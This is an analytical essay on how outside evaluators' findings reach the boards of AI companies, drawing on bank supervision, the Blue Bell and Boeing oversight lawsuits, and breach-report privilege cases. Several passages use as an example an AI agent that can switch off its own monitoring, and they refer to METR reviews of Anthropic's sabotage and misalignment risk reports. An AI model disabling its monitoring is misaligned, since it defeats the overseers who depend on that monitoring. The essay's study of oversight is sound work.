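Depositors and investors did not know about the 31 findings. Examination reports, ratings and supervisory letters are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the agency even when the bank has a copy. The bank may share this information with its directors, officers and employees when their work requires it, and with outside lawyers and auditors under certain conditions, but may not publish it without the agency's permission. The public can read the Silicon Valley Bank letters only because the Federal Reserve made an exception, judging that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy (Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*).

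The usual argument for secrecy is that a published warning can cause the failure it warns about, because customers who hear that a bank is short of cash will withdraw more. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to speak frankly to examiners, but it removes the pressure that customers and the press would otherwise put on a board. A director of Silicon Valley Bank who wanted faster repairs could have argued with colleagues, spoken to the examiners or resigned, but could not lawfully have published the findings.

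METR's position at Anthropic is almost the opposite of a bank examiner's, since METR may publish its conclusions but has no publicly documented right to send them to directors. An AI company needs less secrecy than a bank because worried customers can stop using a model without causing anything like a bank run.

### Resident examiners and embedded evaluators

Each of the largest US banks has a permanent team of examiners who monitor it all year, and some of them may work on site. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners.

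The largest difference is legal power. Federal law gives examiners access to a bank's books and records, whereas METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it. An MRA is not a court order, but banks know that enforcement can follow. The agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice and fine it for each day the practice continues, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance, without which few banks could stay in business.

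Bank regulators can also act against individual directors and officers. The OCC and FDIC left them out of the new definition of an unsafe practice, partly because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank, so the older, looser standard still applies to individuals. A bank director therefore has a personal reason to read the examination report. An AI company's director who ignores METR's findings risks embarrassment and possibly a shareholder lawsuit, but no agency can remove them from the board for it.

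Staffing is harder to compare. METR has six people at Anthropic. The Federal Reserve had about eight people supervising Silicon Valley Bank while the bank tripled in size, and expanded the team to 20 in 2021. The larger team still needed considerable time for its first assessments, and the satisfactory rating it inherited made it harder to downgrade the bank. An evaluator that has already agreed that a company's risk is very low, as METR did in 2025, could find it similarly awkward to revise that judgment.

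Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The OCC charges fees to the banks it examines, and the FDIC is funded by insurance premiums. The Federal Reserve relies mainly on income from the securities it owns, though it charges the largest firms. A bank cannot withhold the money because it dislikes a report. It can sometimes change regulators by switching to a different type of charter, but since 2010 the law has restricted this for banks under enforcement orders. Anthropic pays METR no fee that it could cut, but it could end METR's access. Senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a job at a bank they supervised, but no law imposes a similar wait on AI evaluators.

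The UK has an arrangement somewhere between the two, called a skilled-person review. Financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report from an outside expert, often an accounting or consulting firm, on a subject the regulator chooses. The regulator approves or appoints the expert, and the regulated firm pays. A government could use a similar power to send an evaluator into an AI company without first hiring a large staff of its own specialists. The company could not narrow the scope of the review or end it early.

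## Blue Bell and Boeing: outside warnings that directors did not see

Silicon Valley Bank's directors did too little about their supervisors' findings, but the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, seem not to have received the warnings about their company. Inspectors and an outside laboratory warned Blue Bell's managers for years before its contaminated ice cream killed three people in 2015. A shareholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court's decision is now a standard authority on what directors must do to learn of dangers at their companies. Boeing's shareholders relied on it when they sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner.

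### Blue Bell's inspections and its board minutes

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), an opinion by Delaware's then chief justice, sets out the history. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it took the shareholder's allegations as true. Many of them rest on inspectors' records and on the company's minutes, which the shareholder had obtained.

| Date | Source of the warning | What it found |
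|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Texas plant | Condensation dripping into cartons and onto wafers |
| March 2010 | Alabama health department, Alabama plant | Equipment left on the floor, a ceiling in disrepair |
| May 2010 | FDA, Texas plant | Ten violations, including another condensation drip |
| July 2011 | Alabama health department | Dripping pipelines, standing water, open tank lids |
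| March 2012 | Inspection of the Oklahoma plant | Conditions that did not minimise contamination |
| March 2012 | Alabama health department | Five changes required |
| March 2013 | Alabama health department | Cleaning and repairs ordered again |
| 2013 | Tests at the company | Five positive results for listeria, a bacterium that can kill |
| 20 and 24 January 2014 | Outside laboratory, Oklahoma plant | A presumptive positive for listeria, then a second positive |
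| April 2014 | Laboratory tests | More listeria in Oklahoma; three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits |
| July 2014 | Alabama health department | Problems similar to those of 2013 |
| 13 February 2015 | Texas health department | Listeria in Blue Bell samples |
| 19 and 21 February 2015 | Company swabs, Texas plant | Listeria |

The FDA took its 2009 and 2010 findings directly to Paul Kruse, the chief executive. He and Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, were responsible for the three plants. In 2014 alone the company had ten positive listeria tests. The outside laboratory's positive results included consecutive samples, which suggested that the cleaning between them had not worked.

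The board met on 29 January 2014, five days after the laboratory's second positive, but the minutes for January, February and March don't mention listeria. In April the directors discussed the plants "briefly", and Bridges passed on a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September he told them that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well". That was the board's only recorded discussion of food safety before the recalls.

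On 19 February 2015, six days after the Texas department's notice, the board met again and did not discuss listeria. The company began a limited recall four days later. Bridges did not tell directors until 25 February that the FDA and Texas inspectors were looking into the recall. By then the bacteria had made people ill. Five adults in Kansas and three in Texas became sick, and three of the Kansas patients died. On 25 March the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff, and on 20 April the company recalled everything it made.

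One director had known about some of the problems for years. Kruse became chairman in 2014 while remaining chief executive, so the person who had the most to explain to the board also ran its meetings. In February 2016 the directors voted to separate the two jobs. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, and all but two directors voted to reverse the decision.

The case finally went to trial in February 2026. An executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the then chief executive had stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). The quality control manager had begun those tests after complaints from the US Army, an important customer. Kruse testified that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, and that the board met monthly, kept detailed minutes and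 had an "open door" for anything else (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). An open door is of limited use to directors who don't know there is anything to ask about.

### The duty to have a system

Directors of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight since a 1996 case about a health care company called Caremark, and lawyers call suits over breaches of that duty Caremark claims. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Directors breach the duty only if they act in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. They may have made no real effort to set up a system that brings them information about the company's central risks, or they may have had a system and consciously ignored it.

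A lower court had dismissed the Blue Bell case. The company had sanitation manuals, regular inspections and an outside laboratory, and managers reported to the board on operations, so the court took the shareholder to be complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because the food safety controls informed managers, not the board. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to pass on important reports. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream. He also observed that managers discuss operations at nearly every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean very little if such discussions satisfied it.

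Such claims are still very hard to win. Delaware judges have said they rest on "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". They dismissed claims against General Motors directors after customers died, and against Citigroup directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages, because both boards had some system for monitoring risk. In one case the court dismissed the claim even though managers had deliberately kept information from the audit committee, because directors whose managers had deceived them had not acted in bad faith.

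Blue Bell was the first company to go through a trial on such a claim. Many others have settled with their insurers' money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). In April 2026, before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how they monitored warnings had raised the court's eyebrows.

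### Boeing before and after it had a safety committee

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the main claim against Boeing's directors proceed. The facts she relied on were again allegations. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but did not address safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers had no standing instruction to report on safety, and employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with directors. The directors heard about the MAX from the chief executive and other managers, who chose what to tell them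 and concentrated on production, cost and competition with Airbus.

The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about a week after the first crash, assuring directors that the plane was safe. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

Many of the warnings at Boeing came from its own staff. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration, its regulator. If managers withhold a test result from both the directors and an outsider who depends on the company for information, the outsider cannot warn the directors about it.

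The Boeing case settled before trial. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* describes the settlement and the shareholders' allegation that the board had overemphasized rapid production.

Boeing then changed how it reported to directors, partly because of agreements with prosecutors, regulators and shareholders. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to make a repair and had not put them back or recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, this time arguing that the board had received warnings about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control and had not acted on them.

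Zurn, who had since joined the state's Supreme Court, dismissed this second suit on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that she observed the shareholders had spent 95 pages reciting three years of routine reports to the board and its committees. She held that the directors had built a robust reporting system and used their judgement about the risks. A warning counts against directors only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of their duty.

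The reporting system protected Boeing's directors from liability, but it did not stop a plane from leaving the factory with bolts missing. The lawyers who commented on the ruling mostly welcomed it. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance notes that courts will not treat recurring reports about operational risks as red flags if managers are responding to them. This is fair to directors who get hundreds of such reports, but it also means that a safety finding that reappears every quarter marked "mitigation under way" might never legally count as a red flag.

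### Does the duty reach AI companies?

The duty applies to the directors of any Delaware corporation. Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose as well as to profit. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are also incorporated in Delaware. A company can reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did in Texas in 2024.

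It is still uncertain how courts would apply the duty to AI. No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from AI models, so a judge could reasonably treat the safety of those models as mission critical, much like food safety at Blue Bell. This would be harder to argue about Alphabet or Meta, which have large advertising businesses.

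If an AI company's board had no system for hearing about dangerous models, it could not defend itself by pointing out that METR had tested them. Blue Bell's directors tried a similar defence when they pointed to the laboratory and the audits. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so a claim that they had no system would probably fail. A shareholder would instead have to show that directors knew of a clear warning and ignored it, and directors would not have known of a warning that managers had filtered out.

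A claim would be stronger if the company had broken a law than if its model were dangerous but lawful. Zurn distinguished between business risks, which directors may weigh, and legal obligations, which they must follow. A developer that ignored its own published safety framework could be breaking state law in California, New York or Illinois. The duty of oversight may also cover little of the harm done by users. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports a recent decision that directors' oversight concerns compliance inside the company, not misconduct by third parties.

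OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, which has no shareholders to bring such a suit. Complaints about the Foundation's directors would more likely come from the attorneys general.

Managers who withhold a warning may face more legal risk than the directors who never received it. In a case about the drug company Teligent, the court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known problems with the FDA. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court dismissed the claim against the finance chief because FDA compliance was not one of his core responsibilities. So a head of safety at an AI company who suppressed an evaluator's finding could be at more risk than a colleague in another department who also knew about it,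 though a shareholder who sued would still have to show bad faith.

### How a warning gets lost

The simplest way to filter findings is to leave some out. Blue Bell's managers told the board about the outside sanitation audit that had gone well but, according to the shareholder, did not mention the outside laboratory's positive tests. A director who heard about the audit might reasonably have concluded that outsiders were checking the plants and were satisfied.

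A softened warning mentions the subject but omits how serious the problem is. In the passage of the February 2015 minutes that Strine quotes, Bridges mentioned the FDA, the Texas inspectors and a recall, but not that the problem was a potentially deadly bacterium. A manager at an AI company might likewise report that an evaluator had "identified opportunities to strengthen monitoring" when the evaluator had written that an agent could switch the monitoring off.

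Merging results hides a bad one among several better ones. Suppose an evaluator gives a company ten findings, and the company fixes nine minor ones within a week. The tenth is that the agent can switch off its monitoring, and nobody knows how to fix it. A manager could truthfully tell directors that the company had resolved 90% of the findings. Ratings can also hide a bad result, even when outsiders write them, as Silicon Valley Bank's satisfactory grades did.

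Telling a board about a warning late can be as damaging as not telling it at all. Thirteen months passed between the laboratory's first positive result of 2014 and the board's first discussion of the recall. At an AI company, a delay of a week could matter as much if the launch happened during that week.

Managers can also report a problem as fixed when it isn't. Kruse assured the FDA in 2009 that Blue Bell took condensation seriously, and ten months later the FDA found condensation dripping in the same plant. Managers often make such reports sincerely, because they ordered the repair and assume it worked. A director can learn more by asking who tested the repair and whether that person also made it.

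### Why people withhold bad news

Psychologists have found this reluctance even among people with little reason to fear punishment. In an experiment published in 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students take a telephone message telling a stranger to call home for either good or bad news. The students passed on the message more often and more fully when the news was good. They had not caused the bad news and the stranger was not their boss, so fear of punishment can hardly explain the difference.

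People have more to lose at work. In 1962 William Read published a study of 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors at three large companies, comparing what the two people in each pair thought the subordinate's main problems were. Subordinates who were keener on promotion tended to communicate their problems less accurately, especially when they didn't trust the superior. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% of them could recall at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would see them negatively.

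These are small studies, and none of them followed an outsider's report up to a board. An outsider's written report should be harder to suppress than an employee's worry, since someone outside the company has a copy. But the people who must pass it on have the same motives, and it may have to go through many of them in turn. If an engineer, a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive each pass on four-fifths of the serious points they receive, the directors get about two-fifths of the original points. The four-fifths figure is invented, but the example shows how much can be lost without anyone hiding a report.

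### Summary and dilution

Some filtering is necessary. Delaware's courts accept that directors cannot know every detail of what a company does, and they leave the level of detail largely to the board. Boards may meet only a few times a year. Shareholders filled 95 pages with the reports that Boeing's board received, and more reports might not have helped anyone notice the missing bolts.

Raw results can also mislead directors. The laboratory's first finding in January 2014 was a presumptive positive, which normally needs a second test to confirm it. A director who saw only that result might have demanded a costly shutdown over a false alarm. Similarly, an AI model may fail a test because the evaluator set up the test wrongly. Managers can catch such errors and explain what a finding means for a launch, which an evaluator may not know.

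Lawyers may have another reason to keep reports short. Shareholders can often obtain board papers before they sue and quote them in the lawsuit. However, Boeing's papers helped its directors in 2026 because they showed that the board had been paying attention. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain processes for escalating and fixing problems, and record how directors engaged with the risks reported to them.

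A summary dilutes a report when it leaves out something that would have changed the directors' decision, as a ten-page summary does if it describes the evaluator's methods at length but omits the worst finding. Two pages can be enough for a 61-page report if they give the worst finding, how serious the evaluator thinks it is, whether managers disagree, and what remains unfixed. A good summary also treats welcome and unwelcome results alike.

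Managers are poorly placed to judge their own summaries by this standard, since they may sincerely think a result that embarrasses them is unimportant. The evaluator can better judge whether a summary is faithful, and directors could ask it to check the summary before they read it. Directors would also need access to the evaluator's original report, since the evaluator can only object to what managers show it.

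## Capital One: how legal privilege changes who may read a report

If a lawyer has told an investigator not to write a report, directors have no original to compare with a summary. Lawyers in the United States often do this after data breaches, partly because of a case involving the bank Capital One. The bank and its lawyers hired a security firm to find out how a hacker had stolen the data of 100 million customers. The firm's report went to the board and many other readers, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing.

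### Two protections

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Legal privilege lets a company refuse in two situations.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to seek or give legal advice. It can also cover communications with an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice, such as an accountant who explains the client's tax records. It does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer who has told the company's lawyer that a server was unprotected must still answer truthfully if the other side in a lawsuit asks about the server.

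Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its advisers prepare because of a lawsuit they face or reasonably expect. An opponent can sometimes overcome the protection by showing that it substantially needs the document and has no other reasonable way to get the same information.

The company has to prove that a protection applies, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021). This is difficult after a breach because the company needs the same facts to repair its systems and to defend itself in court. Judges therefore try to determine which of these purposes the report was written for.

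### The Mandiant report

Hutnik's *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report* (2020) says that Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant in November 2015 to help if hackers ever got in. The bank discovered the March 2019 data theft in July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On 24 July the bank and Debevoise signed a new agreement with Mandiant. Byte Back's *Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (2020) quotes its terms, which put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction but kept the services it had already agreed to provide to the bank: responding to the incident, analysing the evidence and helping with repairs.

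Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September. The report then went to the bank's legal department, the board, four regulators, the outside auditor and "dozens" of employees, according to a court passage quoted in Nebraska Banker, a trade magazine. It set out a timeline, explained which controls had failed and recommended repairs. Capital One's directors were better served than most directors in the cases so far, because they received Mandiant's own report about two months after the bank discovered the theft.

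The report's wide circulation counted against the bank in court. On 26 May 2020, a magistrate judge ordered the bank to disclose it. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four reasons for the order: the bank had a long relationship with Mandiant, the services were identical under the old and new agreements, the bank had recorded Mandiant's retainer as a "business-critical" cost and not a legal one, and the report's wide distribution showed that it was important to business and regulatory matters. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* adds that the bank had also used the report for its Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures.

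District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order on 25 June. According to Hutnik, Trenga accepted that litigation was a real prospect when Mandiant did the work, but found the bank had not shown that Mandiant's report would have been substantially different without that prospect.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that the court treated distribution to in-house lawyers, directors and technical staff as evidence of the report's purpose. The judges looked at the circulation as a whole, and the identical services may have mattered more, so the ruling doesn't show that the bank lost because its directors read the report. Still, a cautious lawyer reading the ruling will notice that the board was on a list of recipients that hurt the client's case.

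The bank's directors had previously been less well informed. In a separate order, the OCC (2020) found that the board had failed to hold managers accountable for some weaknesses that internal audit had raised. According to a passage of the order quoted by SecureWorld, internal audit had also missed many weaknesses in the bank's cloud computing systems and had not reported effectively to the audit committee on those it found. The OCC required the board to appoint a compliance committee made up mostly of outside directors.

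### Clark Hill and Rutter's

Two rulings in 2021 made lawyers more nervous. In one, a client had sued the law firm Clark Hill after a cyberattack. Clark Hill told the court that it had run two investigations, one for business purposes by its usual security company, eSentire, and one for its lawyers by the consultancy Duff & Phelps. The court did not believe there had been two. Wilson Sonsini reports that there was no comparable eSentire report and no sworn statement that a separate investigation had taken place. Duff & Phelps had also recommended repairs, which suggested to the court that Clark Hill wanted the consultancy's security expertise rather than legal advice.

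Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost its privilege claim in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation*, a 2021 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Rutter's had hired lawyers the day it received two security alerts, and the lawyers hired the investigator Kroll the next day. But Kroll's contract described its task as finding out whether anyone had stolen data. The court reasoned that a company that did not know whether a breach had occurred could not yet have expected a lawsuit. The company's own witness testified that he had not been thinking about lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work anyway.

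The witness had also declared that the report might not have been necessary without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify affected customers. The court replied that only litigation counts for work-product protection. On that reasoning, an AI developer's incident report would not qualify either if the developer wrote it because state law required it.

The table sets these cases beside two earlier ones in which the company won.

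| Case | Who received the investigator's report or findings | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | The lawyers, but not the team repairing the systems | Yes, for the lawyers' investigation |
| Experian, 2017 | Outside lawyers, then in-house lawyers; the response team did not get the full report | Yes |
| Capital One, 2020 | Outside and in-house lawyers, directors, four regulators, the auditor, dozens of staff | No |
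| Clark Hill, 2021 | Lawyers, selected leaders, IT staff, the FBI | No |
| Rutter's, 2021 | The company directly | No |

Who received the report was only one factor in these rulings, and Target was already facing lawsuits when its investigator wrote the report. But companies have tended to win these privilege disputes when the people repairing the systems did not read the lawyers' report. The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, found the same pattern in three cases that upheld privilege.

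### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers who manage breach responses, the investigators they hire, insurers and regulators. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, and later sent everyone a summary to correct. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, also used data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check the results.

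All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half routinely told the investigator not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of his cases produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three-quarters now produce none. Several lawyers were least willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been very poor.

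Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One described the guidelines as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable.

Lawyers were particularly worried about written recommendations. If an investigator proposes nine improvements in writing and the company makes three, a plaintiff can use the other six against it after the next breach. Some lawyers therefore asked to hear recommendations aloud and kept them out of the report. Without a written list, it is hard to check a year later whether the company made the recommended repairs.

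Most lawyers limited the important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical staff might join a call to explain a system and then have to leave. Investigators said this slowed their work, and that IT managers with no outside report to show senior managers lost a useful argument for a bigger budget.

The lawyers had reasonable answers to some of this. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case the chief executive blamed the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed the intrusion had started earlier. Some written recommendations are boilerplate, or advertisements for the investigator's other services. A few lawyers preferred written reports, including one who thought a company without a report or recommendations would look as if it was hiding something.

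These interviews are better evidence of how the practice works than of how common it is, because the researchers looked for specialists, often through insurers' lists of approved law firms. They also did not interview companies' own general counsel, who would probably know best what directors heard.

### What directors and regulators may see

A company can normally share legal advice with its directors without losing the privilege, because it needs them to act on the advice. Delaware courts generally let directors see advice the company received during their term, unless they have become the company's adversaries. Privilege therefore restricts other readers more than it restricts the board. One lawyer in the study had presented an investigator's recommendations at a board meeting, and directors may listen more closely to a lawyer discussing liability than to an engineer discussing technical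 problems.

The safest practice for a lawyer is still to brief directors orally and keep no detailed record, but the lack of a record can hurt directors later. In 2026 Boeing's board papers helped its directors win dismissal of the lawsuit over the panel that blew out of a 737-9, although earlier papers had counted against the board in the lawsuit over the two 737 MAX crashes. Directors who heard of a danger only in a privileged briefing might have to give up the privilege to prove they dealt with it.

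Privilege causes more problems for the unusual oversight bodies at AI companies. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, can attend the business's board meetings only as an observer. Lawyers often ask observers to leave during legal advice because their presence might waive the privilege. To keep the privilege, OpenAI could argue that the business and the Foundation that controls it have a common legal interest. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, so its lawyers might hesitate to show them a privileged report about a model.

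Showing a privileged document to an outsider can waive the privilege for everyone. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the document goes to an opponent. Selective waiver would let a company show a document to a regulator and still withhold it from private plaintiffs, but most federal appeals courts that have considered the idea have rejected it. In the Capital One case, the magistrate judge left open whether the bank had waived protection by giving the report to four regulators, according to *Data Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged* (Heuer, 2020).

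Congress has largely solved this problem for banks. Since 2006, federal law has let a bank give privileged material to its supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, so the bank's lawyers have less reason to withhold it. A 2022 law gives similar protection to companies that must report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

An AI company that voluntarily sends a risk assessment to a government testing institute could not rely on the bank rule. Its lawyers may prefer to answer questions by telephone, as some lawyers in the study did with regulators. One regulator said that by then he asked for reports only half-heartedly, because usually nobody had written one.

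### Privileged reviews of AI models

Testing a new model before launch is more like a routine security check than an investigation of a breach, and companies can rarely withhold routine checks from opponents in a lawsuit. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court refused because the audits were normal business, even though Premera had lawyers supervise them. AI developers promise in their published safety frameworks to test their models, so they too would struggle to argue that the tests were mainly for legal advice.

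Weak privilege protection does not necessarily produce candid reports. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they tried to prevent pre-breach assessments that made a client look bad. One had asked for a terrible assessment to stay in draft, and another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. An evaluator could face similar pressure if an AI company hired it through a law firm, and the company's directors might not know that anyone had softened the result.

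Privilege would fit better when a lawyer needs a review to advise on whether the company is complying with a law such as California's SB 53, or when the company is investigating an incident that is likely to lead to lawsuits. Courts have protected security assessments that lawyers needed for compliance advice. If lawyers ran an incident investigation the way they run breach investigations, the chief executive and some directors could receive the findings while the safety staff and internal audit did not. That would reverse the usual problem, in which the safety team has the finding and directors may not. Directors might then have nobody inside the company who was allowed to read the report and able to tell them whether it was right.

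OpenAI was more open after the Hugging Face attack. It published its own account and let METR and Redwood publish theirs, within limits. Another company, or OpenAI after an incident that injured people, might follow its lawyers' advice and do neither.

NDTV reports that METR cannot see Anthropic's legally privileged material. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for this, because showing a lawyer's memo to an outsider could waive the privilege. An agreement between METR and Anthropic that nothing had been waived would not bind a third party who later sued. But the rule also gives Anthropic's lawyers some control over what METR sees. METR may be unable to see an investigation they commission, even though it could see the same work done by the safety team. METR could still examine the underlying logs and ask engineers what had happened.

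### One report for the facts, one for the lawyers

A company can reduce the conflict by separating the investigation it needs for business purposes from the one it needs for litigation. Squire Patton Boggs' *3 Ways to Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling* (2021) advises companies to consider this two-track approach, with privilege covering only the track conducted in anticipation of litigation. Judge Trenga also suggested using different vendors, contracts or teams for the two kinds of work. Target did something like this, though mainly because the payment card companies required an investigation of their own. Most of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said two-track investigations were not common.

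At an AI company, the first report could describe what the model did, which safeguards failed and what needs fixing. It would go to the safety team, internal audit, the directors and any embedded evaluator. The second would discuss who might sue and what the company should argue, and only the company's lawyers and directors would need it. The company would have to accept that plaintiffs could probably obtain the first report. Clark Hill's experience suggests that the company must also produce a complete factual report, not just sign a second contract.

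The most candid material could still end up in the lawyers' report, leaving a bland factual report for everyone else. Directors can read both, so they are well placed to notice this. If a danger appears only in the lawyers' report, they can ask for it to be added to the factual one, where the people who have to fix the model will learn about it.

Schwarcz and colleagues instead propose changing the law to keep incident-response material confidential whether or not lawyers are involved, while requiring breached companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then record their findings and recommend repairs without first considering how their words would look in court. A similar rule for AI incidents would remove one reason for withholding a report from a company's own safety staff, though legislators would have to decide which evidence the company must disclose.

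## Proposals for a direct line from evaluators to AI company boards

Splitting an investigation into a factual report and a legal one helps to settle what directors may read, but not who sends them the factual report or when. Researchers and evaluators have published several relevant proposals, but these mostly concern access and publication and discuss directors only briefly.

### What the proposals say about directors

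The most developed route to the board is through internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares staffing the department with the company's own employees, an outside provider, or a mixture of the two, called co-sourcing. Under co-sourcing, the head of internal audit is an employee who plans the work and reports to the board, and outside specialists help with audits that need their expertise. The paper favours having an employee in this role because she can bring in different experts as the models change. An evaluator who worked for her would have an indirect line to the board, through her.

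The paper's example of co-sourcing is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. METR dealt with Anthropic's staff, so the review is a weak example of an evaluator reaching directors.

The paper also divides audits by subject. A model-level audit tests what a model can do, a system-level audit tests the monitoring and access controls around it, and a governance-level audit examines release decisions, escalation and the board's own oversight. Governance-level audits are the cheapest, and they could check whether evaluators' findings had reached the directors. But governance can look sound on paper while the controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented procedures for handling incidents but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

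This route is slow. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, and even a rapid assurance review takes six to eight weeks. A head of internal audit who received a worrying result ten days before a launch would have to pass it on unchecked or hold it until after the launch.

The paper points out that the EU's Code of Practice expects companies to report the results of internal assurance to the board or an equivalent body. Those results concern how well the company manages risk, and would include an evaluator's test results only if someone added them.

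Besides arguing for internal audit, Schuett has written with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier about how to design an AI ethics board, a panel that reviews a company's decisions and may or may not have the power to bind it. Members of an ethics board need not be company directors, so a finding sent to a panel of outside advisers may reach people who can object to a launch but nobody who can stop it.

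Brundage and colleagues are more definite. They would give the full report to boards as well as executives. The report would state its scope, reasoning and assurance level, so a director could tell how far the auditor had relied on the company's word. A level 1 audit is limited in time and mainly covers a particular system. Level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, draws on more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. Each conclusion would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they change. This should stop a manager from citing a June audit to support a model that changed in July. However, their executive summary doesn't say who should receive the report first, or by when, so an executive could have it for a month before the board did.

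Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of bodies that should hear about serious or unresolved concerns. They also want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least quarterly, including any recommendations the company has not yet addressed, and the company to publish a plan in response. Directors would find the unaddressed recommendations as useful as the uncorrected errors that auditors must give audit committees under AS 1301, but only the serious or unresolved concerns would go straight to directors.

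METR published its own terms on 14 October 2026, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. None of the terms that Reuters lists involves the board. Directors also need to talk to the evaluator without managers present, as staff would in a private interview.

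METR's terms have still improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it under an agreement that predated the new arrangement. Anthropic did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this second review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

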